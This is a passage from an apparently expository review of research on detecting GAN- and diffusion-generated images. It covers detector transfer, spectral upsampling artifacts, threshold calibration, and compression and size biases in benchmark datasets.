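But this can't be the whole explanation. Blur also removes fine detail, yet on its own it raised AP on GauGAN only to 74.7%, compared with 97.5% for JPEG alone, and it made CRN and IMLE images much harder to detect. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, asked the original researchers about the differing results, and the researchers agreed that it was hard to say exactly why augmentation helps.

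Wang and colleagues also varied the number of object classes in the training data. Using fewer classes reduces the number of images as well, so they trained other detectors on a random share of the images from all 20 classes. Pairing the two sets of results by size separates variety from quantity:

| Training images | Mean AP with fewer classes (%) | Mean AP with all 20 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
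| 72,000 | 81.3 (2 classes) | 87.8 |
| 144,000 | 85.4 (4 classes) | 89.6 |
| 288,000 | 87.9 (8 classes) | 90.2 |
| 576,000 | 91.4 (16 classes) | 90.6 |

With the same number of images, training on more classes adds about 6 points in the first row and nothing in the last. Each class came from a separate ProGAN, so more classes also meant more sets of learned weights. This fits the idea that a fingerprint has a common part and an individual part, since the individual part of any one ProGAN becomes less useful to the detector as more ProGANs are added.

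Frank and Holz rebuilt the study from scratch, using about 590 GPU hours, and confirmed its main trends. Without augmentation, their mean AP was 89.7%, against the original 90.1%. With blur and JPEG augmentation, it was 91.4%, against 90.8%, and the figures for BigGAN, CycleGAN and GauGAN were all within 2 points of the originals.

The results on SITD, SAN and DeepFake were unstable. For example, three runs with the same settings gave 84.8%, 85.9% and 90.7% on SITD. A small misreading of the method had a larger effect. Frank and Holz at first applied blur and JPEG together to half of the images and left the other half untouched, whereas the original procedure leaves only a quarter untouched. AP on DeepFake was 93.7% with the misread version and 73.0% with the corrected one, so the steep fall there depends heavily on how the images are altered.

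They also found that training on more image classes helps only when the images are augmented. Without augmentation, mean AP was 90.4% with two classes and 89.7% with 20, and AP on GauGAN fell from 76.7% to 68.2%. Training on more ProGANs may have taught the detector features common to ProGANs that GauGAN may not share.

### What the test generators have in common

Wang and colleagues suggest that images from today's convolutional networks "share some common systematic flaws". Their results support this for the 11 generators they tested, but all of these produce images through a series of convolutions and upsampling steps, which could be the source of the shared flaws. The most informative results are for CRN and IMLE, which are not GANs. The detector still scored about 99% on their images, so what it learned from ProGAN wasn't a signature of adversarial training.

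The flaw also doesn't seem to be a set of strong spectral peaks. The researchers subtracted a blurred copy from each image and averaged the spectra of up to 2,000 images per source. Most generators showed regular dots or lines, but ProGAN and BigGAN showed few. A detector trained on ProGAN therefore had little chance to learn such peaks, yet it recognised images from generators that had them. An average spectrum can miss traces that change with the content, so the flaw could still be a weaker effect of upsampling. The detector's scores had little relation to visual quality, with only a weak link on BigGAN and StarGAN, so it wasn't simply detecting bad pictures.

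Wang and colleagues tested whether ProGAN's architecture alone could produce the trace. They fitted a separate ProGAN generator to each of 44,000 photographs, without a discriminator, adjusting its weights until it reproduced the photograph as closely as possible. A detector trained on these copies reached 100% AP on StarGAN, 98.2% on CRN and 93.1% on SAN, but only 52.3% on StyleGAN and 49.0% on GauGAN. It reached only 62.0% on images from a normally trained ProGAN. The architecture leaves traces that other generators share, but the weights a GAN learns in normal training must change those traces or add others.

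The spectral results of Frank and Holz give upsampling a larger role. They trained one classifier on the pixels of ProGAN images and photographs and another on their cosine transforms. Without augmentation, the results on other GANs were as follows:

| AP (%) | Upsampling | Pixels | Cosine transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | fixed rule, then filter | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| BigGAN | fixed rule, then filter | 77.0 | 87.5 |
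| GauGAN | fixed rule, then filter | 73.5 | 96.0 |
| CycleGAN | transposed convolution | 81.9 | 63.1 |
| StarGAN | transposed convolution | 100 | 97.2 |

ProGAN also upsamples with a fixed rule followed by a filter. The spectral classifier was at least as good as the pixel classifier on the three GANs that upsample this way, and worse on the two that use transposed convolutions. This is the reverse of the pattern for the CycleGAN classifier, which recognised StarGAN but not GauGAN. StarGAN is a partial exception, since 97.2% is still very high.

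How well a detector transfers also depends on which GAN it was trained on. Frank and Holz trained one detector on ProGAN and another on StyleGAN2, each using only images of cats and horses. On CycleGAN, the ProGAN detector had an average precision of 82.8% and the StyleGAN2 detector 61.8%. But the StyleGAN2 detector reached 98.5% on ProGAN, while the ProGAN detector reached only 87.6% on StyleGAN2. If all GANs shared a single signature to the same degree, the results would not be this uneven.

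### A different threshold for each GAN

A high AP can hide a badly placed threshold, and with several GANs there may be no threshold that suits them all. Suppose a detector gives these scores to images from two GANs and to photographs from each GAN's training data:

| | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GAN A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| GAN B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.25, 0.40 |

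Within each row, every generated image scores higher than every photograph, so AP and AUC are 100% for both GANs. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies all eight images correctly for GAN A but misses every fake from GAN B, where its accuracy is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 makes GAN B's results perfect but mislabels three of the four photographs in GAN A's row. No single threshold classifies more than 13 of the 16 images correctly.

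Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold affected their detector's accuracy. With the threshold from training, the detector was 70.2% accurate on BigGAN and 87.1% on StyleGAN. With the best possible threshold for each, it would have been 81.1% and 96.8% accurate. Resetting the threshold using one photograph and one fake from each test set raised accuracy to 74.0% on BigGAN and 91.9% on StyleGAN, but lowered it from 91.7% to 86.0% on StarGAN. The threshold therefore explained only some of the errors on BigGAN, because the detector's scores for BigGAN images also overlapped with its scores for photographs.

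Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test in *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?* They retrained seven detectors on the same ProGAN data and tested them with photographs from other collections. Several had an AUC above 90%, but accuracy at a fixed threshold was much lower. The researchers also measured how many fakes a detector finds when its threshold flags only a small share of real pictures, which matters to a website where nearly all pictures are real.

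The most useful change was to the first layer of the ResNet-50, which normally moves its filter two pixels at a time and so immediately halves the width and height of the image data. Removing this downsampling preserves more fine detail. Accuracy on BigGAN rose from 59.2% to 93.5%, and the share of BigGAN images detected at a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 45.2% to 92.0%.

Cozzolino, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Universal GAN Image Detection*, kept this change and added a training stage before the one in which the network learns to separate real images from fake ones. In the added stage, the network was trained to produce similar features for several altered versions of each image. The alterations included compression, blur, noise and colour changes. The table shows results on 256×256-pixel images from GANs that weren't in the training data, including RelGAN, which edits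 faces.

| (%) | Wang's detector: AUC | Wang's detector: accuracy | Wang's detector: fakes found at 1% false alarms | Without early halving: fakes found | With the added stage: fakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 95.4 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 76.9 | 97.3 |
| StyleGAN2 | 94.6 | 71.5 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 77.6 |
| BigGAN | 90.0 | 59.2 | 16.2 | 70.5 | 91.0 |
| CycleGAN | 96.8 | 77.4 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 88.6 |
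| StarGAN | 97.8 | 84.3 | 65.5 | 81.2 | 97.9 |
| RelGAN | 91.4 | 63.6 | 24.9 | 52.1 | 93.7 |
| GauGAN | 97.5 | 82.5 | 61.3 | 77.4 | 89.6 |

A detector with an AUC of 90.0% on BigGAN found fewer than one fake in six at the strict threshold. The accuracy of the detector without early halving also needs careful interpretation, because the published figures imply that, at its fixed threshold, it labelled about one photograph in ten as fake. It still improves on Wang's detector. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it found 97.5% of BigGAN images, while Wang's found 64.3%.

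With the added stage, one threshold gave at least 89% accuracy on every GAN in the study. Large threshold drift is therefore a weakness of particular detectors, not an unavoidable result of differences between GANs. The results suggest that these GANs share detectable traces and that a detector's scores depend on how closely a new GAN's traces resemble those of the training GAN.

Gragnaniello and colleagues also cast doubt on whether ProGAN is an especially good GAN to train on. When they trained the version without early halving on images from 23 StyleGAN2 networks, it was 96.5% accurate on CycleGAN, compared with 90.3% after training on ProGAN. Frank and Holz had found the opposite with two StyleGAN2 networks and the ordinary ResNet-50. The number of networks and the design of the detector may both have contributed to the difference.

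Compression and resizing remained serious problems. Gragnaniello and colleagues call the effects of shrinking images to half size catastrophic, as one would expect if the traces that different GANs share are mostly fine detail.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *General GAN-generated Image Detection by Data Augmentation in Fingerprint Domain*, attributed detectors' poor transfer to fingerprints specific to each GAN architecture, and tried to imitate those of unfamiliar architectures. They used an autoencoder trained mainly on photographs to reconstruct each ProGAN image, and took the difference between the image and its reconstruction as the fingerprint. They then multiplied the fingerprint by a random number between −5 and 5, or mixed it with fingerprints from other images, and added the result back to the reconstruction.

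The detector trained with random scaling averaged 84.7% accuracy on six unfamiliar GANs, compared with 74.6% for the earlier detector trained with blur and JPEG compression. Mean average precision (AP) hardly changed, from 93.2% to 92.9%. On BigGAN, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 81.2%, while AP rose only from 83.3% to 85.3%. The new training mostly moved scores to the correct side of the threshold and didn't separate real images from fakes much better. The improvement therefore doesn't show that architecture-specific fingerprints had been preventing detection.

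### Newer GANs

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, tested 11 detectors on a benchmark that includes the newer GANs StyleGAN3, StyleGAN-XL, R3GAN and StyleSwin, which is built from transformer layers. They retrained every detector on four object classes, with fakes from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the five detectors shown below, AIDE and SAFE are recent designs. SAFE preserves local detail by cropping images instead of resizing them.

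| Correctly labelled (%) | StyleGAN3 | StyleGAN-XL | StyleSwin | R3GAN | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's detector | 9.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 98 to 99 |
| NPR | 63.6 | 28.2 | 77.7 | 8.4 | 92 to 94 |
| Ojha's CLIP detector | 82.6 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 94.1 | 73 to 77 |
| AIDE | 91.1 | 91.7 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 85 to 87 |
| SAFE | 92.9 | 89.7 | 99.3 | 91.2 | 96 to 97 |

Wang's detector flagged 2.3% of R3GAN images and 1.4% of real photographs as fake, so at this threshold it could barely tell them apart. NPR, which looks at differences inside 2×2 blocks, also failed on R3GAN, though it did fairly well on StyleSwin. But SAFE detected 91.2% of R3GAN images with few false alarms, so R3GAN's images must share something with the fakes it was trained on. Those fakes came from both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion, so the experiment can't show which of the two accounts for the similarity.

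Older GAN images can be just as difficult to detect once they have been through a website. Whichfaceisreal.com offers StyleGAN faces and photographs, all as JPEG files. The original detector of Wang and colleagues was 83.6% accurate on 2,000 of these images, or 74.9% if they were resized first. The version that Li, Yan and colleagues retrained found only 0.2% of the site's fakes, and SAFE found 20.7%. The retrained version was trained on four classes instead of 20, which may be one reason for the difference, given how much the variety of training data mattered in the earlier experiments.

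A detector no longer needs a huge training set to transfer from ProGAN to the older GANs. Willi and colleagues found that a linear CLIP detector trained on only 1,000 ProGAN images and 1,000 photographs was very accurate on ForenSynths, a dataset of mostly GAN images. They also note that the best threshold still varies between generators, so a detector needs recalibrating for a new source.

Other recent results show limits to predicting transfer from a generator's parts. *Adaptive Forensic Feature Refinement via Intrinsic Importance Perception* (2026) lists BigGAN among the generators that caused the sharpest drops in performance for specialised detectors on a benchmark of mostly diffusion models. *REALIS* (2026) found that two diffusion models with the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev were harder to detect than FLUX.1-dev itself, so even a shared final component doesn't guarantee that a detector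 will carry over.

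## Whether the spectral trace is unavoidable

Transfer tests show which traces GANs share, but not whether a generator has to leave them. Durall and colleagues held that high-frequency distortion arises regardless of architecture, and Dzanic and colleagues built a detector that relies on this distortion. If a single component causes the distortion, replacing only that component should remove it.

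### Changing only the last upsampling step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) ran this experiment in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, changing only the last upsampling step. They reasoned that the inner layers can't produce the highest frequencies directly, because those frequencies exist only at full resolution and a smaller grid has too few values to hold them.

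In the original GANs this step was a transposed convolution with a 4×4 filter. Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested twelve replacements, combining three ways of enlarging the grid (inserting zeros, nearest-neighbour copying or bilinear blending) with four filter designs (one layer of 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 filters, or three layers of 5×5 filters). They trained the original and all twelve replacements for DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP, 39 GANs in all, on 128×128-pixel CelebA faces. The three families shared an architecture but used different losses, and the discriminator stayed the same within each family.

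The radial spectra of 4,000 real and 4,000 generated images were averaged and compared by eye over the top quarter of the frequency range. All 15 GANs that inserted zeros in the last step had the distortion, even with larger or additional filters. Of the 24 that copied or blended pixels, 22 did not.

They then trained Dzanic's classifier on photographs and on images from each original GAN, and tested it on images from the modified versions. The table shows the results for a single layer of 5×5 filters, along with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality that compares the features a pretrained network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID indicates better quality.

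| Last enlargement | Fakes detected (%): DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP | FID: DCGAN | LSGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion | 84.8 | 88.2 | 99.8 | 69.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 48.7 |
| Bilinear | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 84.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 |

Across all filter designs, the classifier detected between 67.7% and 99.9% of images made with zero insertion, but at most 0.5% of those made with copying or blending. The original GANs had FIDs of 88.6, 73.3 and 60.6, so copying or blending gave images of comparable quality. But zero insertion with the same 5×5 filters gave even better FIDs, so avoiding the distortion may have slightly reduced image quality.

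The detection rate counts only generated images, so a rate near zero doesn't mean that the classifier did worse than guessing. It had learned only from fakes made with transposed convolutions, and its failure shows that the cue it learned was absent from the images it missed. A retrained classifier might still detect them.

The spectral comparison also covers only the range from 0.75 to 1, on a scale where 1 is the corner of the spectrum. Patterns that repeat every four pixels lie at 0.5 or below, so the unchanged transposed convolutions deeper in the network could still have left traces outside this range.

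The result held on bedrooms but only partly on StarGAN, where the classifier detected 64.3% of images with zero insertion, 52.1% with nearest-neighbour copying and none with bilinear blending. Chandrasegaran and colleagues don't explain the difference or claim that changing the last step always works. They were looking for counterexamples, and even one convolutional generator without the distortion refutes the claim that all must have it.

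In earlier work, Durall and colleagues credited an extra loss term with correcting the spectra of their GANs, but their published code combined this term with nearest-neighbour upsampling and three layers of 5×5 filters in the last step. Chandrasegaran and colleagues got similar spectra from that design without the extra term.

### Zero insertion, small filters or the discriminator

Zero insertion copies low frequencies into the high range, but the filter that follows could in principle suppress the copy. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020), in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that small filters have too little freedom to control high frequencies well, as Dzanic and colleagues also suspected. If the starting weights of a k×k filter are independent random numbers, its responses at two diagonally adjacent frequencies on a d×d grid have a correlation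 of magnitude

$$\frac{\sin^2(\pi k/d)}{k^2 \sin^2(\pi/d)}$$

For a 5×5 filter, this is 0.23 on an 8×8 grid and 0.995 on a 128×128 grid. The finest detail depends on the last layers, which work on the largest grids, so the generator has the least control over the detail that requires the most precision.

GANs might also learn fine detail badly because photographs contain little of it. To test this, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal multiplied the pixels of each training image by 1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, which swaps low and high frequencies without losing any information. They trained GANs on the resulting face images and reversed the swap in the generated images before measuring quality. FID rose from 21.0 to 328.7 for WGAN-GP, from 8.7 to 23.1 for ProGAN and from 6.1 to 343.6 for StyleGAN2.

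GANs are therefore biased against high frequencies, but this test can't show where the bias arises, because the swap changes what both networks have to learn. Filter size also can't explain why the distortion appeared and disappeared in Chandrasegaran's experiment, where the filters stayed at 5×5 and only the enlargement changed.

A third explanation is that the discriminator discards high frequencies as it shrinks an image in steps before classifying it, so the generator gets no gradient for correcting them. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) recounts this argument.

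In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) tested the generator and discriminator separately to distinguish between the explanations. They first trained a ProGAN generator without a discriminator to reproduce ten given images, using squared pixel error as the loss. With bilinear upsampling, the generator struggled with high frequencies throughout training. With nearest-neighbour upsampling, it learned them late. Zero insertion avoided this delay but produced too much of the highest frequency.

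Adding a loss that compares the logarithms of the spectra removed the excess. The learned filters could therefore remove it, but the pixel loss penalized it only slightly. Suppose the generator makes a frequency of strength 100 too strong by 10%, and doubles one of strength 1. The squared errors are 100 and 1, so training concentrates on the strong frequency. With natural logarithms, the squared errors are 0.009 and 0.48, so the weak frequency contributes more to the loss.

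To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator and used the discriminator's gradients to adjust the pixels of ten images directly. On artificial images with equally strong patterns at a low and a high frequency, both patterns improved at about the same pace. The discriminator had trouble with weak frequencies, whether high or low. In photographs the high frequencies are the weak ones, so the discriminator appears unable to detect fine detail. The discriminator's downsampling steps also harmed the training signal by adding artifacts.

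Schwarz and colleagues ran the experiment that best separates the effect of zero insertion from that of a poor training signal. They trained ProGANs with different upsampling layers and improved the training signal by giving each a second discriminator that received only the radial spectrum. This greatly reduced the peak from zero insertion but didn't quite eliminate it, which suggests that neither is the whole cause.

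They also retrained a version of Dzanic's classifier for each GAN. On cats, the classifier was 77% accurate with zero insertion and 62% with either nearest-neighbour or bilinear layers. On faces, it was 66% accurate with zero insertion, 62% with nearest-neighbour and 57% with bilinear. Each test had only about 200 images, so the differences on faces could be due to chance, though the difference on cats is clear.

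Both factors therefore seem to contribute. Zero insertion adds the excess, and ordinary training does too little to make the filters remove it. The problem can occur without a discriminator. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained an autoencoder to reproduce 512-pixel photographs, and its images also had the distortion with zero insertion but not with copying or blending.

Copying or blending doesn't guarantee a realistic spectrum, though. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear upsampling, yet Schwarz and colleagues found a peak at the highest frequencies of its images. Their retrained classifier was 92% accurate on StyleGAN2's cats and dogs and 99% accurate on its 1024-pixel faces. Further training with the spectral discriminator lowered accuracy to 80% on cats, 66% on dogs and 94% on faces, but it also made the images somewhat worse, and FID on dogs rose from 7.4 to 12.1. Even for ProGAN with nearest-neighbour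 layers and no spectral discriminator, the retrained classifier was 72% accurate on faces and 88% on cats. The near-zero detection rates in Chandrasegaran's experiment may therefore be due in large part to the choice of training images.

The strength of the trace can also differ between networks of the same design. *Towards the Detection of AI-Synthesized Human Face Images* (2024) found a lot of high-frequency noise in the average spectrum of ProGAN faces, whereas Wang and colleagues had found few regular artifacts in images from their ProGANs. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) compared ProGAN and StyleGAN faces with photographs and found that each GAN's spectrum differed from that of the photographs in its own way, generally more at higher frequencies.

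### StyleGAN3 as a test of detectors

A new version of StyleGAN soon showed how detectors cope when a generator's upsampling changes. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) introduced StyleGAN3 to fix a problem with animation. In StyleGAN2, fine details such as hair tend to stick to fixed pixel positions while the face moves. The paper traced this to aliasing, in which frequencies too high for a grid show up as false patterns, and attributed the aliasing to imperfect upsampling filters and the nonlinear steps between layers.

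StyleGAN3 replaces bilinear upsampling with a longer filter that cuts off unwanted frequencies much more sharply. It also raises the resolution before each nonlinear step, then filters the result and shrinks it again. Karras and colleagues found that the filters had to weaken unwanted frequencies by more than 100 decibels, to less than a hundred-thousandth of their strength. Bilinear upsampling left 0.8% in the earlier ripple example.

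The average spectrum of StyleGAN3 faces closely matched that of the training photographs, and matched it better than the spectra of two earlier GANs did. The discriminator was unchanged, so improvements to the generator alone can apparently produce a realistic spectrum. But StyleGAN2 wasn't in the comparison, and the redesign changed much more than the upsampling filter, including the generator's input, so the result can't show how much the new filter contributed.

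NVIDIA, which developed StyleGAN3, gave forensic researchers test images before it released the code. Luebke reports in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* that a detector called GAN-Scanner reached up to 95% accuracy on these images without having trained on any from StyleGAN3. A detector that relied only on traces of the old upsampling should have failed on them.

The winning detector, from *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues, 2022), averages the scores of five networks whose training data differed in subject, generator or processing. Its AUC was 99.95%, but the task was easier than it sounds because the training data included StyleGAN2 images and photographs from the same collections as the test photographs.

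The five networks' separate results are more informative. One, trained only on animal faces without JPEG compression, had an AUC of at least 99.9% on unprocessed StyleGAN3 images of human faces, but only 42% to 43% on those that had been resized and compressed. Another, trained only on human faces with compression, had an AUC above 99.9% on StyleGAN3's human faces, processed or not, but about 60% on its animals. A change of subject or processing therefore lowered these networks' AUC far more than the redesigned generator did.

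Other detectors have done worse. In the later benchmark by Li, Yan and colleagues, Wang's retrained detector missed most StyleGAN3 images, although SAFE detected most of them. *ForensicsForest Family* (2023) reports that several standard networks were less accurate on StyleGAN3 than on its predecessors, even when trained on StyleGAN3 images. But the StyleGAN3 training set was small, so the redesign may not be the reason for the lower accuracy.

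The redesign may also have introduced new traces. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes bands in the skin texture of nearly every StyleGAN3 face in a published selection and almost hexagonal patterns in a pair of glasses. The StyleGAN2 samples did not have the bands.

### One missing cue

An image can lack one spectral cue and still be easy to detect as generated. Chandrasegaran and colleagues found no high-frequency distortion in images from CRN and IMLE, but Wang's detector, trained on ProGAN, had an average precision of about 99% on both. When Frank and colleagues weakened StyleGAN's spectral grid with smoother upsampling, a small convolutional network still separated the generated images from photographs perfectly.

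Whether a generated image is detected can depend as much on the detector as on the generator. Cozzolino and colleagues retrained Zhang's spectrum classifier on ProGAN, where its AUC was 98.7% on 256-pixel images. On StyleGAN2 images of the same size, its AUC fell to 55.7%, while their own pixel-based detector reached 99.0%. The StyleGAN2 images therefore contained ample evidence that they were generated, but the spectrum classifier had learned to use different features.

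Retraining can restore some of a detector's lost accuracy. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020) examined GANs trained with a correction to the spectrum. Existing spectral detectors did little better than guessing on their images, but a detector retrained on images from Durall's corrected GANs was about 80% accurate. People can also remove or disguise traces on purpose, so the absence of a known trace doesn't prove that a picture is a photograph.

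## Whether detectors respond to the generator or to how the data were prepared

A detector can pass a transfer test without learning anything about generators. Researchers usually download photographs as JPEG files, but they make the fakes themselves and often save them in the lossless PNG format. The two classes then differ in compression, and often in size and subject. If the training and test sets share these differences, a detector that has learned them will seem to work on every generator. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem back to at least 2013, when a study pointed out that the forged and untouched pictures in a collection of edited photographs had different JPEG qualities.

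### A rule that reads only compression

Suppose a test set has 100 photographs saved as JPEG files and 100 generated images saved as PNG files. A rule labels an image real if its pixels show JPEG's 8-pixel grid, and fake otherwise. It labels all 200 correctly, whether the fakes come from ProGAN, BigGAN or a diffusion model, so it appears to detect a signature common to all generators. If someone then saves the fakes as JPEGs at the same quality as the photographs, the rule labels all 200 images real. Its accuracy is still 100% on the photographs but falls to 0% on the fakes, which makes 50% overall.

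Converting the photographs to PNG wouldn't help, because the grid stays in the pixels. Random compression during training, which Wang and colleagues used, helps only partly. If it affects half of each class, all 100 photographs still have the grid, but so do 50 of the 100 fakes, so the rule is right 75% of the time. Compressing every image would defeat this rule. But Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues point out in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) that the photographs would then have gone through JPEG twice and the fakes once, which is another difference a detector could learn.

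Some published test sets are almost as easy to solve. In Chameleon, which was used to help decide when to stop training FOX, all 14,863 real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. Pandey (2026) notes in *Déjà VAE* that width alone therefore identifies 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms.

The StyleGAN faces and photographs from whichfaceisreal.com have a similar flaw. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) checked 250 files of each kind and found that all the photographs shared one quantisation table, the list of numbers that sets how coarsely JPEG rounds, and all the StyleGAN images shared a different one. A version of the detector AIDE trained on ProGAN had an AUC of 99.6% on the full set of 2,000 faces, but Singh and colleagues can't say how much of that comes from compression. On 80 screenshots its AUC was 45.6%,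 not clearly different from chance. The drop could reflect unfamiliar generators and subjects, or the loss of a compression cue.

A flaw in the data doesn't prove that a detector used it, though. The detectors that Pandey tested on Chameleon first resize or crop every image to a fixed square. Removing the size cue lowered the share of fakes they caught by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Compression and size in GenImage

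Grommelt and colleagues measured the effect on GenImage, a benchmark that combines ImageNet photographs with images from BigGAN and seven diffusion models. The photographs are JPEG files, mostly at quality 96, and the fakes are PNG files. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each generator in turn and tested it on all eight.

When the researchers compressed the test images at quality 95, the detector trained on BigGAN labelled every fake as real. Either compression had erased BigGAN's trace, or the detector had learned that compressed images are real. To test whether such detectors respond to compression itself, the researchers used losslessly stored photographs of faces, which contain no generator's trace to erase. A detector trained on Midjourney images labelled 80.5% of them as real. This rose to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60, which showed that the detector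 was treating compression as a sign of a real image.

They then retrained the detectors using only photographs of quality 96 and fakes compressed at the same quality. The new BigGAN detector's performance barely fell even at quality 60. Much of BigGAN's trace had therefore survived compression, but the original detector had not used it.

Detectors also made the most mistakes on photographs about as large as the fakes they had trained on. The BigGAN detector, for example, made mistakes mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, close to BigGAN's 128. A network that first resizes every image to 224×224 enlarges BigGAN's images and shrinks most photographs, and it can learn to recognise the marks each operation leaves.

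In their final experiment, Grommelt and colleagues matched photographs and generated images in both compression and size. They used the three generators that produce 512×512 images (two versions of Stable Diffusion, and Wukong) and photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels, keeping the same mix of subjects in each class. This cut the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Mean accuracy across the eight generators still rose, from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, which has a different design. However, the matched detectors were also tested on differently prepared images, with PNG files compressed at quality 96, so the training data may not explain the whole gain.

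The improvement surprised the researchers. Every part of GenImage has the same compression bias, so they had expected the bias to make transfer look better. They suggest that a detector without the shortcut has to learn more robust traces of generation. Accuracy on Wukong after training on Stable Diffusion did fall as they had expected, by about 7 points, so the shared image size had exaggerated the similarity between these two generators.

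### Fakes made from their own originals

Even with equal compression and size, photographs and fakes can show different subjects or have different styles. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, avoid this by making each fake from a photograph. AutoGAN had earlier done something similar for CycleGAN. With E for the encoder of a latent diffusion model and D for its decoder, the fake version of a photograph x is

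$$x_{fake} = D(E(x))$$

Each copy has the same subject, size and colours as its photograph and looks almost identical, but the decoder computed every pixel. Copying skips the diffusion step, so making copies of 179,257 photographs took little compute. In one version of the training, each photograph and its copy appear in the same batch with identical crops.

The main comparison was with a detector by Corvi and colleagues, which uses the same network and the same photographs. Its fakes were all 256×256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. During training, random crops were resized to 256×256, so fakes were only enlarged, while photographs were sometimes shrunk. The detector learned this difference. When Rajan and colleagues shrank Stable Diffusion images slightly, its fake scores for them dropped sharply, and when they enlarged photographs, it misclassified more of them. Resizing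 affected the detectors trained on copies much less.

The next table shows results after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes.

| Correctly labelled (%) | Photographs | Stable Diffusion | Midjourney | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi's detector | 98.4 | 77.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| Trained on copies | 99.9 | 86.5 | 70.7 | 61.3 |
| Trained on copies, paired in each batch | 99.5 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 76.4 |

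Matching also reduced the amount of data needed. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 fakes for training, the detector trained on copies found 83.4% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate, and Corvi's found 46.5%.

A detector can learn a decoder's trace from images that aren't photographs and show none of the subjects it will be tested on. Rajan and colleagues trained another detector on 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs, and on copies of those patterns. It detected at least 98.2% of unprocessed fakes from each of six sources, but it also mislabelled 15% of real images as fake.

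Guillaro and colleagues include the diffusion step in their method, B-Free. They use a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that fills in missing parts of a picture. If nothing is missing, it regenerates the whole picture with the same content. They regenerated 51,517 photographs this way, then made further versions in which the model replaced one object. In some of these, they pasted the original background back, so part of the fake consisted of real pixels.

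They trained the same network on several kinds of fakes and averaged the results over seven generators and three social networks:

| Training fakes | AUC (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| Autoencoder copies | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Regenerated photographs | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Regenerated photographs, some with an object replaced | 98.0 | 92.2 |
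| The same, with more kinds of replacement and processing | 99.3 | 96.4 |

Replacing the fakes made from descriptions with copies added almost 19 points of accuracy but only about one point of AUC. The detector trained on the fakes made from descriptions already ranked images well, so close matching mainly moved scores to the correct side of the threshold. Replacing objects in the images improved both measures.

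### What remains detectable

Part of the trace that remains after matching is in fine detail. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025) found that autoencoder copies differ clearly from their originals at high frequencies, even though the pixels nearly match. It treats this difference as another bias and restores the photograph's high frequencies in the copy. On the upsampling view, the same difference would be part of the fingerprint. Guillaro and colleagues found that regenerated photographs also differ from the originals at the lowest frequencies, which gives a detector more to use after compression.

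Some of these traces are specific to one set of weights. An image that has already come out of a decoder changes little when it goes through the same autoencoder again. Pandey measured this change on losslessly stored images, with photographs matched to the fakes in size. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the generator's own decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical version of that decoder. Shared preparation can't explain this difference. Detectors trained on copies have related limits. Rajan and colleagues' detectors recognised at most 25.9% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose autoencoder is quite different.

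Making fakes from real photographs doesn't remove every unintended difference between the two sets. Some of the training photographs had been saved as WebP, a compressed format, and the fakes made from them lacked its compression artifacts. The detector learned to associate those artifacts with real images, so it rated Stable Diffusion images as less likely to be fake after Rajan and colleagues compressed them as WebP. A detector trained on abstract patterns was much less affected.

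These experiments are harder to run on GANs, because most have no encoder to turn a photograph into the generator's input. Rajan and colleagues describe an earlier attempt in which detectors trained on GAN reconstructions performed worse than those trained on ordinary GAN images, probably because the reconstructions were inaccurate. The best-controlled evidence therefore comes from diffusion models.

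### Earlier transfer results on matched data

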